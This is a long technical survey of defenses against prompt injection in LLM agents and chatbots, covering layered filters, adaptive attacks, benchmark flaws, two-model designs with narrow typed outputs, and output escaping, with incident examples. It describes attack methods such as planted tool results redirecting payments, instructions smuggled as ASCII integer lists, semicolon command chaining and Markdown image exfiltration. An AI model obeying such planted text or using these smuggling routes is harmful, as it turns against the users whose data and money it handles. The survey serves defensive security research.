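*A Layered Security Framework Against Prompt Injection in RAG-Based Chatbots* (Ahmed, Saleem and colleagues, 2026) includes an ablation. It studies customer-support chatbots that retrieve documents to answer questions, and it combines three layers of defense. The first screens the user's message. The second labels each piece of the prompt by its origin and tells the model which labels to obey. The third checks the reply's content rather than its format. It compares the reply with the system prompt to detect leaks, searches for phrases typical of a hijacked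 model, and runs a classifier for harmful content.

| Layers in use | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 71.4% |
| Output check only | 38.6% |
| Message screening and labels | 31.5% |
| All three | 11.3% |

The output check cut the attack success rate by 32.8 percentage points when used alone and by 20.2 points when added to the other two layers. It was the most effective single layer, which makes sense because it can catch an attack no matter how the attacker delivered it.

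However, the evaluation favors the output check. Ahmed and colleagues count a leak as successful if the reply's similarity to the system prompt is at least 0.85, and the output check blocks replies at the same threshold. A leak that scores 0.84 therefore passes the check but doesn't count as a successful attack. The same classifier also both blocks harmful replies and grades them. Only the third attacker goal, making the chatbot abandon its instructions, had a separate judge, GPT-4o. The output check probably contributes less than the table suggests.

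The false-alarm figures have a problem too. Message screening alone wrongly blocked 5.1% of harmless queries, but all three layers together blocked only 4.8%, even though later layers can't release a query that the first one has stopped. Ahmed and colleagues attribute the drop to fewer injections reaching the output check, but harmless queries contain no injections.

### Why success against fixed attacks overstates protection

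The experiments so far all used attacks written in advance. An adaptive attacker, who knows the defense and keeps changing the attack until it works, can make the same defense look much worse.

Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues (2025), in *Indirect Prompt Injections*, tested both situations by placing two filters between an agent and its tools. The Minimizer removes from the agent's requests any private information that the tool doesn't need. The Sanitizer is a language model that rewrites each tool result to leave out anything that looks like an injection. Unlike ParseData, it starts from the full result and removes what seems dangerous, so it has to recognize the attack.

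The Sanitizer reduced the success rate of AgentDojo's fixed important-message attack on GPT-4o from 57.7% to zero. Benign utility fell from 83.0% to 74.1%, a much smaller loss than in Yu and colleagues' combined versions, and utility under attack rose from 50.0% to 69.2%. The Minimizer alone left an attack success rate of 18.2%, and using both filters reduced benign utility to 58.4% without improving security.

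Bhagwatkar and colleagues then attacked the Sanitizer in three stages on AgentDojo's Slack tasks, moving to a stronger attack only when a weaker one had failed. For comparison, they did the same with PromptArmor, another defense that uses a language model to find and remove injections.

| Attacks tried so far | Sanitizer | PromptArmor |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo's fixed template | 0% | 8% |
| Also, injections disguised as harmless information | 12.5% | 72% |
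| Also, attacks that a model revises using the defense's responses | 30% | 75.5% |

The defenses and the tasks stayed the same, and only the attacker's effort changed.

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) used adaptive attacks to defeat 12 published defenses. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them, although the papers introducing most of these defenses had reported attack success rates near zero.

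Part of the explanation is that fixed attack templates often contain obvious signs, such as unusual tags or a demand to ignore earlier instructions. A defense model can learn to remove these without being able to recognize injections in general.

Benchmarks usually report the chance that a single attempt succeeds, but a real attacker may send hundreds of emails. If each attempt had a 0.5% chance of success, roughly the highest rate for the combined version of Tool Result Parsing under the important-message attack, an attacker would have a 39% chance of at least one success in 100 independent attempts. Real attempts aren't independent, which lowers this figure, but an attacker can learn from each failure, which raises it.

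Debenedetti and colleagues designed AgentDojo so that researchers could keep adding new attacks, and warned that it is extremely easy to build a defense that stops any specific attack. Yu and colleagues used only three of its ready-made attack templates. Their attack success rates below 1% are good evidence that the defense stops those templates, but weak evidence that it would stop an attacker who has read the paper.

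The argument applies less to checks written in ordinary code, such as the $200 refund limit, which no wording can get around. An adaptive attacker would ask for $200 instead. Testing with fixed attacks overstates what a model-based filter can recognize. Tests of a coded check may instead leave out attackers who ask for allowed values.

### Flaws in the benchmarks

Bhagwatkar and colleagues also found errors in the benchmarks. In some AgentDojo cases, the planted text replaces information that the user's task requires, such as the amount on a bill, so no agent could complete the task. Some scoring code is also too strict. In one task, the agent must send a colleague a summary, and the code checks that the colleague's inbox has gained exactly one message, so an agent that sends the right summary and one extra message fails. After the researchers corrected such cases, GPT-4o's utility under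 attack without any defense rose from 60.9% to 72.2%.

These errors affect comparisons of utility under attack, including those of Yu and colleagues if they used the uncorrected version. Replaced information can't explain why their agents failed some tasks when there was no attack.

Agent Security Bench, another popular benchmark, had a more serious flaw. It added the attacker's tools to the agent's selection even when the agent hadn't chosen them, then counted any use of them as a successful attack. When the agent could choose freely, the attack success rate fell from 73.6% to 9.3%. A third benchmark, InjecAgent, doesn't measure utility, so a filter that deleted every tool result would get a perfect score.

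Filters may do worse on newer benchmarks. *StepGuard* (2026) describes the AgentDyn benchmark, which includes longer tasks, plans that change along the way, and helpful instructions from third parties. Such instructions are common in real work. For example, a supplier's email may explain how to return a broken jug, and a filter that deletes everything resembling a command would delete the explanation too.

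### Malicious values that look valid

Yu and colleagues describe an attack that their method doesn't stop. A user asks an agent to send a payment to Doctor John, and the agent looks up the doctor's email address. Planted text in the result gives the attacker's address instead. This address passes ParseData because it is an email address, as expected. CheckTool doesn't flag the text because it doesn't ask for any tool call. The agent then sends the user's payment to the attacker.

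Debenedetti and colleagues give a similar example, in which a hotel's listing contains an instruction to always recommend that hotel. Even designs that isolate the model reading the listing would still be vulnerable, because the attack changes the answer but not the agent's actions.

AgentDojo mainly tests whether an attacker can trigger unauthorized actions, so its attack success rates provide little evidence about attacks like these. Yu and colleagues knew of no comprehensive benchmark for such attacks.

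The phishing detector has a simpler version of the same weakness. An injection that makes it answer in YAML causes an error, but a successful claim that the page is a training exercise produces a valid "false". The second kind of injection was also more effective. With the simple prompt, claims that a page was legitimate worked on GPT-5 58.3% of the time.

| What the attacker attempts | Example | What a format or field check does |
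|---|---|---|
| Broken format | "Woof," in a true-or-false field | Stops the value, but the application still lacks an answer |
| Value outside the rules | A sentence where a date belongs, or a $5,000 refund | Stops it every time if ordinary code applies the rule |
| Instruction inside permitted free text | A command in an email that the agent has to summarize | Passes it |
| Plausible malicious value | The attacker's email address for Doctor John, or "false" for a phishing page | Passes it |

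None of these experiments counted out-of-range values separately, so the second row rests on how such checks work and not on a measurement.

A lookup in trusted records can catch some of the values in the last row. If Doctor John is already in the user's address book, code can compare the two addresses and stop the payment if they differ. InjectDefuser similarly uses a list of real brand domains, but it has the model make the comparison. If the doctor is new, the user may have no record to compare with, and the planted address may be the only one the agent can find.

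## Designs that let only narrow data types through

ParseData protects an agent only if the model that extracts the data ignores any instructions in the text. Some researchers assume, more pessimistically, that an attacker who can put text in front of a model may control everything the model writes. They therefore split the agent into two models. One reads the untrusted text but has no tools. The other has the tools but receives only booleans (true or false), numbers and choices from a fixed list.

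The case for format checks as a security measure is strongest in these designs, because the format itself blocks the attack. Planted text may completely take over the model that reads it, but a true-or-false field cannot carry a command to forward the user's mailbox.

### From the Dual LLM pattern to CaMeL

Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, proposed the split. A privileged model takes the user's request and calls tools, while a quarantined model handles emails, web pages and other untrusted text. Ordinary software called the controller passes data between them. If a user asks for a summary of the latest email, the process has three steps:

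1. The privileged model asks for the email. The controller fetches it and stores it under the name $VAR1.
2. The privileged model asks for a summary of $VAR1. The controller gives the email to the quarantined model and stores the reply as $VAR2.
3. The privileged model tells the controller to display $VAR2. The user reads the summary, but the privileged model has received only the two names.

This example doesn't use format checks, since the summary is free text that stays sealed. But Willison allowed one exception, for when the quarantined model sorts text into fixed categories. The controller can then confirm that the output is one of those categories and pass it on. The designs in the rest of this section build on that exception.

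Willison called his own solution "pretty bad". It is complicated to build, and a single mistake that lets untrusted text through makes the effort worthless. He also doubted the usual alternative of asking the user to approve each action, because people would learn to click "OK" without reading.

The pattern also doesn't guarantee that the quarantined model's answers are correct. In an example from Willison's later post on the subject, a user writes, "Send Bob the document he requested in our last meeting". The quarantined model has to find Bob's address in the meeting notes, and a line planted there can make it return the attacker's address instead. More generally, the formal analysis *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) explains that an injection can't add a tool call to the plan, but it can make an answer wrong, and the plan then uses that answer.

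Google DeepMind's CaMeL (2025) addresses this gap. The privileged model writes the whole plan as a small program before any model reads untrusted data. The software that runs the program tracks where each value came from and checks that data goes only to permitted places. In an example from *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), an email address extracted by the quarantined model stays marked as untrusted wherever the program uses it. A policy can then block the program from sending a confidential document to that address.

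CaMeL's weakness is that it can't change its plan in response to the text it reads. *Trident* (2026), which introduces a newer design, compares several of these systems. With GPT-4.1 and no attacker, CaMeL completed 42.3% of AgentDojo's tasks, compared with 82.5% for an undefended agent. On another benchmark, where most tasks require the agent to base its plan on untrusted text, CaMeL completed the task in only 116 of 1,215 runs. In 574 of the others, its policy blocked a call that contained nothing from the attacker. No attack succeeded on either benchmark, but an agent this limited would be of little use for such tasks.

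### How many bits a field can carry

If the text is to affect the plan, some information has to pass from the reading model to the planning model. Information capacity measures the most a field can carry. A field with n possible values has a capacity of

$$C = \log_2 n \text{ bits}$$

and the capacities of separate fields add up.

| Output | Possible values | Capacity |
|---|---|---|
| True or false | 2 | 1 bit |
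| "refund", "reject" or "escalate" | 3 | 1.6 bits |
| Two scores from 0 to 10 | 121 | 6.9 bits |
| An amount from $0.00 to $200.00 | 20,001 | 14.3 bits |
| A five-digit order number | 100,000 | 16.6 bits |
| 200 characters of free text | 95²⁰⁰ | about 1,314 bits |

The last row assumes text made of the 95 characters on a standard English keyboard, including the space, at 6.57 bits each. At that rate, the sentence "please record the jug as cracked and refund $39" takes about 309 bits. English is predictable, so compression could reduce this, but not to the 6.9 bits that two review scores carry. An attacker who fully controls both scores can choose among 121 messages, and the developer has already decided what each one means.

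However, limiting capacity reduces the number of messages an attacker can choose from without limiting the harm each one can do. Choosing between "refund" and "reject" takes a single bit, whether the payment is $39 or $39,000.

### FIDES and its labels

Microsoft's FIDES, described in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025), uses types to determine how far untrusted data may influence a plan. It labels every piece of data as trusted or untrusted and records who may read it. When it combines two pieces, the result is untrusted if either piece was, and only people who could read both may read it.

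In FIDES, if untrusted text enters the planning model's context, everything that model then decides counts as untrusted, and a policy can block important actions such as payments. FIDES therefore keeps such text in variables and gives the planning model two tools. One has an isolated model answer a question about a variable, in a format the planning model specifies. The other reveals a variable's contents to the planning model.

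Costa and colleagues add the answer's type to its label and order the types by information capacity:

$$\text{bool} \sqsubseteq \text{enum}[a, b, c] \sqsubseteq \text{string}$$

Here enum means a choice from a fixed list, string means free text, and the symbol ⊑ means that the type on the left carries no more information than the one on the right. A policy can then treat an untrusted boolean differently from an untrusted string. For example, a user might ask the agent to check three emails and create a calendar event if one of them requests a meeting. The planning model queries the isolated model, which returns one bit indicating whether there is a request. If there is, the planning model has the isolated model extract the details into a variable, then passes the variable to the calendar without reading it.

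The label records the type of each value but doesn't track how much information the values carry in total. Under the rule for combining labels, two booleans together still count as a boolean, although they carry two bits. A planning model that asked 300 yes-or-no questions could receive 300 bits without any change to the type in the label.

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o, using an attack that assumes the attacker knows the agent's tools. The last column shows the average of the task completion rates in the benchmark's four environments without an attack.

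| Agent | Successful injections, by AgentDojo's count | After manual review | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic agent | 160 | 152 | 84% |
| Basic agent with policy checks | 20 | 0 | 42% |
| FIDES without policy checks | 23 | 21 | 61% |
| FIDES with policy checks | 3 | 0 | 50% |

The policy checks stopped the attacks, since no injections succeeded even against the basic agent when it used them. FIDES completed more tasks overall under those checks, because hiding untrusted text let the agent do more before a policy blocked it. With o1, a stronger reasoning model, its lead over the basic agent with policy checks grew from 8 to 16 percentage points. But in AgentDojo's travel environment with GPT-4o, FIDES completed 41% of tasks and the basic agent with the same checks completed 73%. The policies allowed many travel tools to run on untrusted data, so the checks didn't lower the basic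 agent's completion rate there, while FIDES still had to handle that data through variables.

The zeros depend partly on the reviewers' judgment. The cases they removed included attacks that the policy allowed, such as sending a Slack message without a link, and attacks that changed only the text of a reply.

Costa and colleagues left constrained decoding out of the evaluation because they found it unnecessary for most AgentDojo tasks. The tested version therefore didn't restrict the isolated model's answers to a specific type. The results are good evidence for labels and policies, but they don't show whether narrow types stop injections.

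### Type-directed privilege separation

Jacob and colleagues tested that idea. In their design, the quarantined model can send the privileged model integers, decimal numbers, booleans and choices from a fixed list, alone or in short lists and objects. They call this package a handoff and enforce its schema with model providers' structured-output features. Free text can go only into sealed variables, as in Willison's pattern.

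They built three agents, each in an undefended and a defended version. The attack in each case was one fixed piece of planted text.

| Agent | Model | Tasks completed: undefended → defended | Attack success rate: undefended → defended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online shopping | GPT-4o | 21.8% → 22.4% | 31.7% → 0.0% |
| Calendar scheduling | GPT-4o | 90.0% → 91.0% | 63.0% → 0.0% |
| Software bug fixing | GPT-5.2 | 68.3% → 45.0% | 98.9% → 0.0% |

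The shopping agent had to find products matching 500 requests in a simulated store. A planted review said the product was a banned substance and told the agent to leave the page. In the defended version, the quarantined model scored each review from 0 to 10 on how strongly it supported the product and, separately, on how relevant it was. The privileged model received the median of each score and the number of reviews. Both versions completed about a fifth of the tasks because the benchmark is hard.

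The scheduling agent arranged meetings by email for 100 pairs of simulated people. The attacker posed as a trusted contact and asked for the user's whole calendar. The undefended agent leaked private event descriptions in 63 of the 100 conversations. In the defended version, the quarantined model turns each email into a list of proposed times, chosen from the one-hour slots of a single week. The privileged model compares those times with the calendar and picks new ones. A separate model then writes the reply without reading the attacker's email.

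Bug fixing was much harder to fit into narrow types. The agent had to repair 180 real software bugs, and the attacker inserted a one-line request for an extra file into each bug report. In the defended version, the quarantined model reads the report and returns one of about 50 bug categories, an estimate of the repair's size, and a list of suspicious regions in the code. Each region has a file number, a first and last line, and a role, such as "suspected to contain the bug". A planning model that has never read the report then writes three repair plans. Another model that has read the report chooses the best plan and returns only its number. The privileged model then repairs the code using the chosen plan and the list of regions.

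The defended agent repaired 81 bugs, compared with 123 for the undefended one. Jacob and colleagues attribute the difference to the loss of explanations in bug reports, which often matter for the repair but don't fit into categories and line numbers. This loss is easier to justify for a public project where anyone can file a bug report than for a company whose programmers write all of them, because the company has less to fear from planted text.

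The three zeros aren't equally strong evidence. In the scheduling test, the model that writes the emails never receives the attacker's request, so rewording the request couldn't help the attacker reach it. In the shopping test, the attacker wants the agent to buy something else, and false review scores could cause that even if no instruction reached the privileged model. The planted review didn't use this method, so the zero in that row depends partly on the choice of attack.

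### Can numbers smuggle in an instruction?

A score from 0 to 10 can't contain a command. Jacob and colleagues argue that this holds for any integer, because a command needs free text. But computers store text as numbers, and a 396-digit integer can hold 200 characters. A list of small integers can also hold text. For example, 73, 103, 110, 111, 114, 101 spells "Ignore" in ASCII.

The attack would work only if the privileged model decoded the numbers and followed the instructions in them. Its input should be scores or line numbers, so it may well treat a strange list as an error. Capable models can decode such lists, but testing is needed to find out whether one would do so unprompted. Jacob and colleagues limit the length of lists to prevent decoding, though none of their three attacks used encoded lists.

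Their bug-fixing handoff shows that narrow fields can together carry a short message. If a project has 4,096 files of up to 1,024 lines each, one region carries 12 bits for the file, 3 for the role and 20 for the two line numbers. Ten regions carry 350 bits, enough for about 53 characters. An attacker would still have trouble using this capacity, because software replaces each file number with a file path and the line numbers have to look plausible.

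Developers can close most of this gap by giving every number a range and every list a maximum length. *Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees* (Nikolić, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that browses websites on which software has hidden all user-written content, such as reviews and comments. To learn what a hidden element contains, the agent must ask a quarantined model a question and choose the type of the answer. Every number must have a minimum and a maximum. The agent can ask up to five questions about each element and offer up to ten options per question, so choices from lists can carry only about 17 bits per element.

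A range in the schema limits how much information a field can carry only if some code enforces it. If the provider doesn't enforce it, as with Anthropic, a score meant to carry 3.5 bits could be an integer of any length. The security argument therefore depends on a validator between the two models.

A handoff's structure can also pass information to the planning model through the length of a list, the order of its items, the presence of an optional field or the failure of a query. *Trident* counts these signals too, unless the schema fixes them or the software hides them.

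### What a false answer can do

A quarantined model that has been deceived can still return a wrong value of the right type. Jacob and colleagues list this as a limitation of their method.

Nikolić and colleagues looked for such attacks on GitLab, a website where programmers store and share code. They had Claude Sonnet 4.6 play an attacker who could choose every answer the quarantined model gave, as long as each had the right type. Most of the attacks it found only made the agent fail at its task, but two were security problems.

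In one example, a user asks the agent to invite Marko to a project called "dotfiles". The agent can't read the project names, so it has a quarantined model check whether each one is "dotfiles". The attacker has planted a project near the top of the list whose name leads the quarantined model to answer "true", so the agent invites Marko to the wrong project. In the other example, the agent gives a stranger with a similar username access to the user's code. Each attack needs only one wrong true-or-false answer, but the attacker has to guess the task in advance and fit the deception into a name.

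Nikolić and colleagues suggest asking about all the candidates at once and treating more than one "true" as a sign of tampering. This works because an attacker who can plant a false "true" can't necessarily turn the real one into a "false".

Reading each piece of text separately also limits the damage. Willison describes an agent that finds this month's invoices by having a separate model read each file and return a boolean. A planted line in one file can make that file look like an invoice, but it can't affect the answers about the others. The shopping agent's median similarly limits the effect of a single fake review. If a product has nine honest reviews with support scores of 8 or 9, one false score of 0 can't move the median below 8, but an attacker who can post ten fake reviews can move it to 0.

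Sealed text can leak private data even though the privileged model never reads it. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* gives an example in which a quarantined model reads an email along with the user's private notes and drafts a reply. An instruction in the email makes the model quote the notes in the draft, which the privileged model sends without reading. The attacker gets the notes even though the instruction never reaches the privileged model. A quarantined model should therefore receive only data that the recipient of its output may see, or the software should track private data and block the reply.

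### Who writes the schema?

The guarantee fails if the attacker can influence the schema. The simplest arrangement is for the developer to write the schema in advance, as Jacob and colleagues did. This is safe but slow. Their bug-fixing schema took considerable testing, and it still lost a third of the repairs.

Nikolić and colleagues have the agent choose a question and a type while it works, which makes the design much more flexible. On ten websites they built themselves, agents completed about as many tasks with the defense as without it, at 1.05 to 1.84 times the cost. However, an agent may ask for more than it needs, and could, for example, work out a hidden name one letter at a time through multiple-choice questions. The instructions prohibit this, and the limits on questions and options partly enforce the rule.

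In *SPA* (2026), the planning model also writes the questions, and the provider's software makes the quarantined model's answers fit the schema for each step. The quarantined model is instructed to return an explicit failure value if the schema has one. Without that value, the planning model couldn't tell whether a false answer was made up by a model that hadn't been compromised or came from an attacker.

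Some tasks need free text no matter who writes the schema. On GitLab, the agents gave up on a few tasks that involved names, email addresses or the contents of files. Nikolić and colleagues then let the quarantined model return text once the user had approved it, and the agents solved as many tasks as undefended agents did. Security on those tasks then depends on the user noticing a planted instruction.

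In a separate test with Claude Sonnet 4, planted instructions on GitLab succeeded in 17% of cases without a defense and never with masking. When the researchers deliberately left one dangerous element unmasked, the rate was 6%. The test had only 12 attacker goals and the error margins were wide, so the exact rates are unreliable. But the 6% result shows that a correct schema doesn't protect the model if untrusted text can reach it by another route.

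A fixed list can also let instructions through if outsiders write its options. For example, a shop might ask the model to choose among product names written by sellers, who could put an instruction in a name. The shop can avoid this by numbering the products and passing on only the number, as long as the software doesn't later replace the number with the seller's text.

### Setting a budget in bits

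*Trident* limits the total information that all the answers in a task can carry. It adds a third model to the planning and quarantined models, which writes the task's permissions based on the user's request before any model has read the data. Ordinary software checks the output of all three models.

Before the agent starts, an administrator sets two budgets in bits. The software charges each typed answer to the influence budget β according to its capacity. It charges one bit to the feedback budget σ for each report of success or failure that hidden data could affect. If everything else stays the same, including the models' random choices and the user's decisions, the attacker can choose among at most

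$$2^{\beta + \sigma}$$

different courses of action. A proof assistant has checked the proof of this bound, which holds even if an attacker controls the quarantined model completely.

Suppose a caterer's email contains an invoice and a planted line saying the caterer's bank details have changed. The planning model receives 1 bit for whether there is an invoice and 1.58 bits for which of three known vendors sent it. The invoice amount stays hidden from the planning model, and a rule caps the payment. The account number comes from the company's own vendor records, so no money can go to the planted account. The attacker can still try to make the agent pay a different known vendor.

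*Trident*'s bound is looser than it sounds, because a typical run on its own benchmark used 19 to 26 bits of influence, depending on the model, and 19 bits are enough to choose among 524,288 courses of action. The main tests also set the budgets too high to have any effect, so their results come from sealing the text, restricting the agent's permissions and asking the user about unusual actions.

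The benchmark, ReplanInject, has 45 tasks, and in 43 of them the untrusted text determines part of the plan. The table gives results under attack for GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, in that order, with every approval request granted.

| Defense | Tasks completed under attack | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20.2% / 58.9% | 68.1% / 12.9% |
| CaMeL | 9.8% / 8.8% | 0.0% / 0.0% |
| FIDES | 5.1% / 3.3% | 0.1% / 0.0% |
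| FIDES with user approvals | 36.6% / 75.2% | 6.5% / 6.0% |
| *Trident* | 54.2% / 64.4% | 4.1% / 3.4% |

CaMeL and the strict form of FIDES stopped nearly every attack but completed very few tasks. Letting users approve exceptions made FIDES much more useful, and with Sonnet 4.5 it completed more tasks than *Trident*. But FIDES's planning model then read free text derived from untrusted data in 73% of runs with GPT-4.1 and 90% with Sonnet 4.5, leaving the user's approval as the only protection.

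An attentive user makes *Trident* much safer. No attack on this benchmark succeeded when the user rejected every request that showed the attacker's action, even if the attack was designed specifically against *Trident*. The agent asked for approval about once per run, and fewer than one request in ten showed an attacker's action. Requests may be rare enough to avoid the careless clicking that worried Willison, but the tests simulated the user's decisions, so they didn't measure how carefully people would read the requests.

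*Trident*'s failures seem to come mainly from model errors rather than from narrow types. In a review of 48 failed runs, only one failed because it needed text that the system kept sealed. In most of the others, the planning model made a wrong choice or the quarantined model gave a wrong answer. Better models should make fewer such mistakes.

A developer also has to consider how well the undefended model resists attacks. On AgentDojo, undefended Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted every attack and completed 86.6% of tasks when there was no attack. With *Trident*, it completed 79.4% at 2.7 times the cost. The defense brought no measurable benefit there, but AgentDojo's attacks are fixed, so the result is weak evidence of how the model would handle a determined attacker. On ReplanInject, about one attack in eight succeeded against the same undefended model.

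### The refund assistant with two models

In a two-model version of the refund assistant, the quarantined model reads the customer's email and returns three fields:

- the order: the customer's first recent order, the second, or "unclear"
- the problem: "damaged", "wrong item", "no longer wanted", "other" or "unclear"
- the number of items affected: 0, 1 or 2

These fields allow 3 × 5 × 3 = 45 combinations, or about 5.5 bits. Ordinary code finds the order through the customer's login and multiplies the number of damaged items by the price in the shop's records. The model no longer writes an amount or an order number, so a refund of −$39 or a refund on a stranger's order can't occur. Code can also apply a simple refund policy. If the policy requires judgment, a second model can use the three fields, the policy and the shop's records to decide on the refund and write the message to the customer.

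Because there are only 45 combinations, the developer can run every one on a sample order and see what the application would pay, which would be impossible to do for every possible email.

| What someone attempts | One model with a free-text message | Two models with narrow fields |
|---|---|---|
| A customer asks for weapon-making instructions | The instructions may appear in the message | The model that writes the message never receives the request |
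| A seller's note asks for the customer's address in a link | The message may leak the address | No effect if both models receive only the shop's own records |
| A seller's note tells the model to reject claims | An honest claim may fail | The same: no effect without the note |
| Hidden text claims that an intact jug is cracked | The shop pays $39 | The shop pays $39 |
| A customer lies about a cracked jug | The shop pays $39 | The shop pays $39 |

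The second and third rows depend on keeping sellers' text, including product names, away from both models. If the quarantined model needs the seller's note to understand the complaint, the note can still cause it to output "no longer wanted" instead of "damaged", and the customer loses the refund.

The last two rows don't improve because a false claim needs no more capacity than a true one, so other rules have to limit the loss. *Relativising Integrity and Robustness* (2026) shows that a list of approved payees stops payments to strangers but not a second payment to someone on the list. Similarly, sending refunds only to the original card doesn't prevent two refunds for the same jug.

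*Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) describes the underlying principle that information can influence a decision without carrying authority. The assistant can learn from the email that a jug is cracked, but only the shop's records determine the price and which card receives the money.

The narrow fields also lose information from honest customers. If a customer writes that the cracked jug cut her hand, the quarantined model may return "damaged" and 1, and she receives $39 and an apology that doesn't mention her injury. The developer could add a boolean for injuries that sends the case to an employee. This gives an attacker one more bit to control, but an attacker who falsely sets it to "true" only gets a person to read the email.

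## Evidence from deployed applications

Many applications can't reduce a model's output to narrow fields. The refund assistant's free-text message, for example, ends up in a browser, in an email program or on an employee's screen. Evidence about what happens there comes from security reviews, reported incidents and practitioners' rankings. This evidence is messier than the experiments, but it covers faults that most of the benchmarks omit.

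### When valid text becomes a command

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit, publishes lists of common software risks. Its entry *LLM05:2025 Improper Output Handling* covers applications that pass model output to another component without enough validation or cleaning. OWASP compares this to giving users indirect access to additional functions, because whoever writes the prompt can influence the output.

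A format check doesn't remove the danger, because the danger depends on where the text goes. A JSON parser accepts the string `<b>refund</b>` like any other text, and a database can store it without effect. A browser, however, treats the tags as instructions and shows the word in bold. Bold type is harmless, but other tags run scripts, and a script on a shop's own page can act with the customer's login.

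The usual remedy is escaping, which replaces characters that have a special meaning at the destination with codes that only display them. For a web page, `<` becomes `&lt;`, so the customer sees the tag as text and the browser doesn't run it. Because escaping treats all text the same way, it doesn't have to recognize an attack, unlike a guardrail, and it doesn't damage a legitimate message that contains a "<".

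In a small test described in *輸出端防禦* ("output-side defense"), the developer Eric (2026) had a local Gemma 4 model summarize an event as a JSON object with four text fields. Five runs used clean material, and five used material with a planted instruction to write HTML and repeat a secret marker. The application then processed each output in two ways. It inserted the fields directly into a web page, and it separately checked the schema, searched for the marker and for links, and escaped whatever remained.

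Four of the five attacked outputs were schema-valid, and all four became active HTML on the first path. The parser rejected the fifth because the model's HTML broke the JSON. None of the attacked outputs became active HTML on the second path, and all five clean summaries kept their text intact.

The second path rejected every attacked output before the escaping step, so those runs didn't test escaping. Eric tested escaping separately with fixed strings. A script tag without a link or marker passed the content review, and escaping turned it into plain text. Ten outputs from one model can't establish a general success rate, and Eric checked for active tags with an HTML parser rather than a browser. But the escaping result doesn't need a large sample because it follows from how HTML works.

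### A remedy for each destination

Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian (2026), in *From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation*, describe eight ways an attacker can reach an old web vulnerability through an LLM application. They argue that the model usually carries the attacker's influence to a component that trusts the model's text, rather than creating the vulnerability itself. The table combines their remedies with those of OWASP and Eric, and adds an entry for terminals.

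| Destination | What unchecked text can do | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Plain text on a web page | Run a script with the reader's login | Escape the text for HTML |
| Formatted text on a web page | The same | Keep only a short list of harmless tags |
| Link or image address | Send private data to an outside server | Allow only listed sites |
| Database | Read, change or delete records | Parameterized queries and a restricted account |
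| Shell (a program that runs typed commands) | Run any command the application may run | A fixed program with separate arguments, or a sandbox |
| XML parser | Read files on the server | Switch off external references |
| Template engine (software that fills in page templates) | Run code on the server | Treat the output as data, never as the template |
| Terminal | Change or hide what the user sees | Remove control codes |

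Each remedy works for only one kind of destination. Eric warns that a function that makes text safe inside a paragraph doesn't make it safe inside a script or a web address. An application that sends the refund message to both a web page and a database therefore has to treat it separately for each, once the destination is known.

The developer writes a parameterized query in advance, such as `SELECT status FROM orders WHERE order_id = ?`. The database treats whatever replaces the `?` as a value and never runs it as a command. This is enough to prevent SQL injection when the model supplies only that value.

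Giving the model a slot to fill in a fixed query doesn't help when the application has the model write the whole query. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian describe an experiment by Pedro and colleagues in which a plain English request for the contents of the users table became a working database query. For such applications, Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian recommend a read-only account, an allowlist of tables, and code that parses the query and rejects destructive operations. The read-only account alone would not have blocked this query, because the query only reads data.

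The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre's *Artificial intelligence insecure output handling* advises developers never to execute model output automatically. Snyk Labs found this problem in a tool that lets AI assistants run Amazon cloud commands. According to Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian, the tool would also run a second command placed after a semicolon. An instruction hidden in a project file could make a coding assistant add such a command to a harmless request. The combined command was still a string, so a schema that required only a string would have accepted it.

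If the application starts one fixed program and passes each argument separately, the semicolon loses its special meaning. That doesn't work for an application meant to run code the model writes. It needs a sandbox, an isolated environment where bad code can still run but has limited access to files and networks.

Willison describes a leak in which an attacker gets a chatbot to display an image whose web address contains private data. Chat pages often turn Markdown, a simple notation for formatted text, into images and links. An image is more dangerous than a link because the browser requests it without waiting for a click, and that request sends the data to the attacker's server.

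The address can be a valid string, so the application has to check where it leads. Code can extract the site's name and compare it with a list of allowed sites. A Content Security Policy, which tells the browser where a website may load content from, adds a second barrier if the code misses an address. The list has to be narrow, because a listed site that forwards requests elsewhere can still pass the data on. Eric suggests putting any link the task needs in a separate field. The refund assistant could also have code build the return label link from the order number, so that the message never needs a link.

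Anthropic designed Claude's tool for fetching web pages to prevent leaks. Willison had been impressed by the design, but he reported in 2026 that Ayush Paul had found a way around it.

Programmers often use AI assistants in a terminal, a text window where invisible control codes can change colors or move the cursor. Embrace The Red's *Terminal DiLLMa* showed in 2024 that applications could pass such codes from a model to the terminal. Trail of Bits' *Deceiving users with ANSI terminal codes in MCP* (2025) reports that version 0.2.76 of Claude Code didn't filter them from tool descriptions or tool outputs, which let an attacker hide malicious instructions from the user. JSON can encode these characters, so a string that passes schema validation can still contain them.

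Checking XML output can itself cause harm, because an XML document can define references to outside files, and some parsers fetch those files as they read. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian constructed a scenario in which an attacker gets the model to include such a reference, and the application's parser then opens a file on the server. An application that parsed the document only to validate it would be just as vulnerable. JSON has no such feature, which is a good reason to prefer it.

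Frameworks that connect models to other software have also had flaws. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian cite LLMSmith, a research tool that traced paths from a user's text through the model to functions that execute code. Its developers reported 20 vulnerabilities across 11 frameworks, and 11 of the flaws received entries in the public vulnerability catalogue. A developer who adds a library to handle model output safely must also keep that library up to date.

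### Failures that a check would have stopped

In 2024, the security researcher Johann Rehberger demonstrated an attack on DeepSeek's chat page, which Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian use as their example of a script reaching a browser. The prompt told the model to decode a piece of encoded text. The model replied with HTML containing a script that could read the user's login token, and the page ran the script. A filter that searched the prompt for script tags would have found none because the text was encoded, but escaping the reply would have stopped the attack regardless of how the model came to write the script.

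In one example, a public chatbot looked up orders by number, and every number was the same three letters followed by six digits. A tester asked for the contact details on an order, and the chatbot returned another customer's email address. Further requests returned street addresses, sometimes for several orders at once. The application never checked that the person asking owned the order, and it didn't limit how many numbers one person could try.

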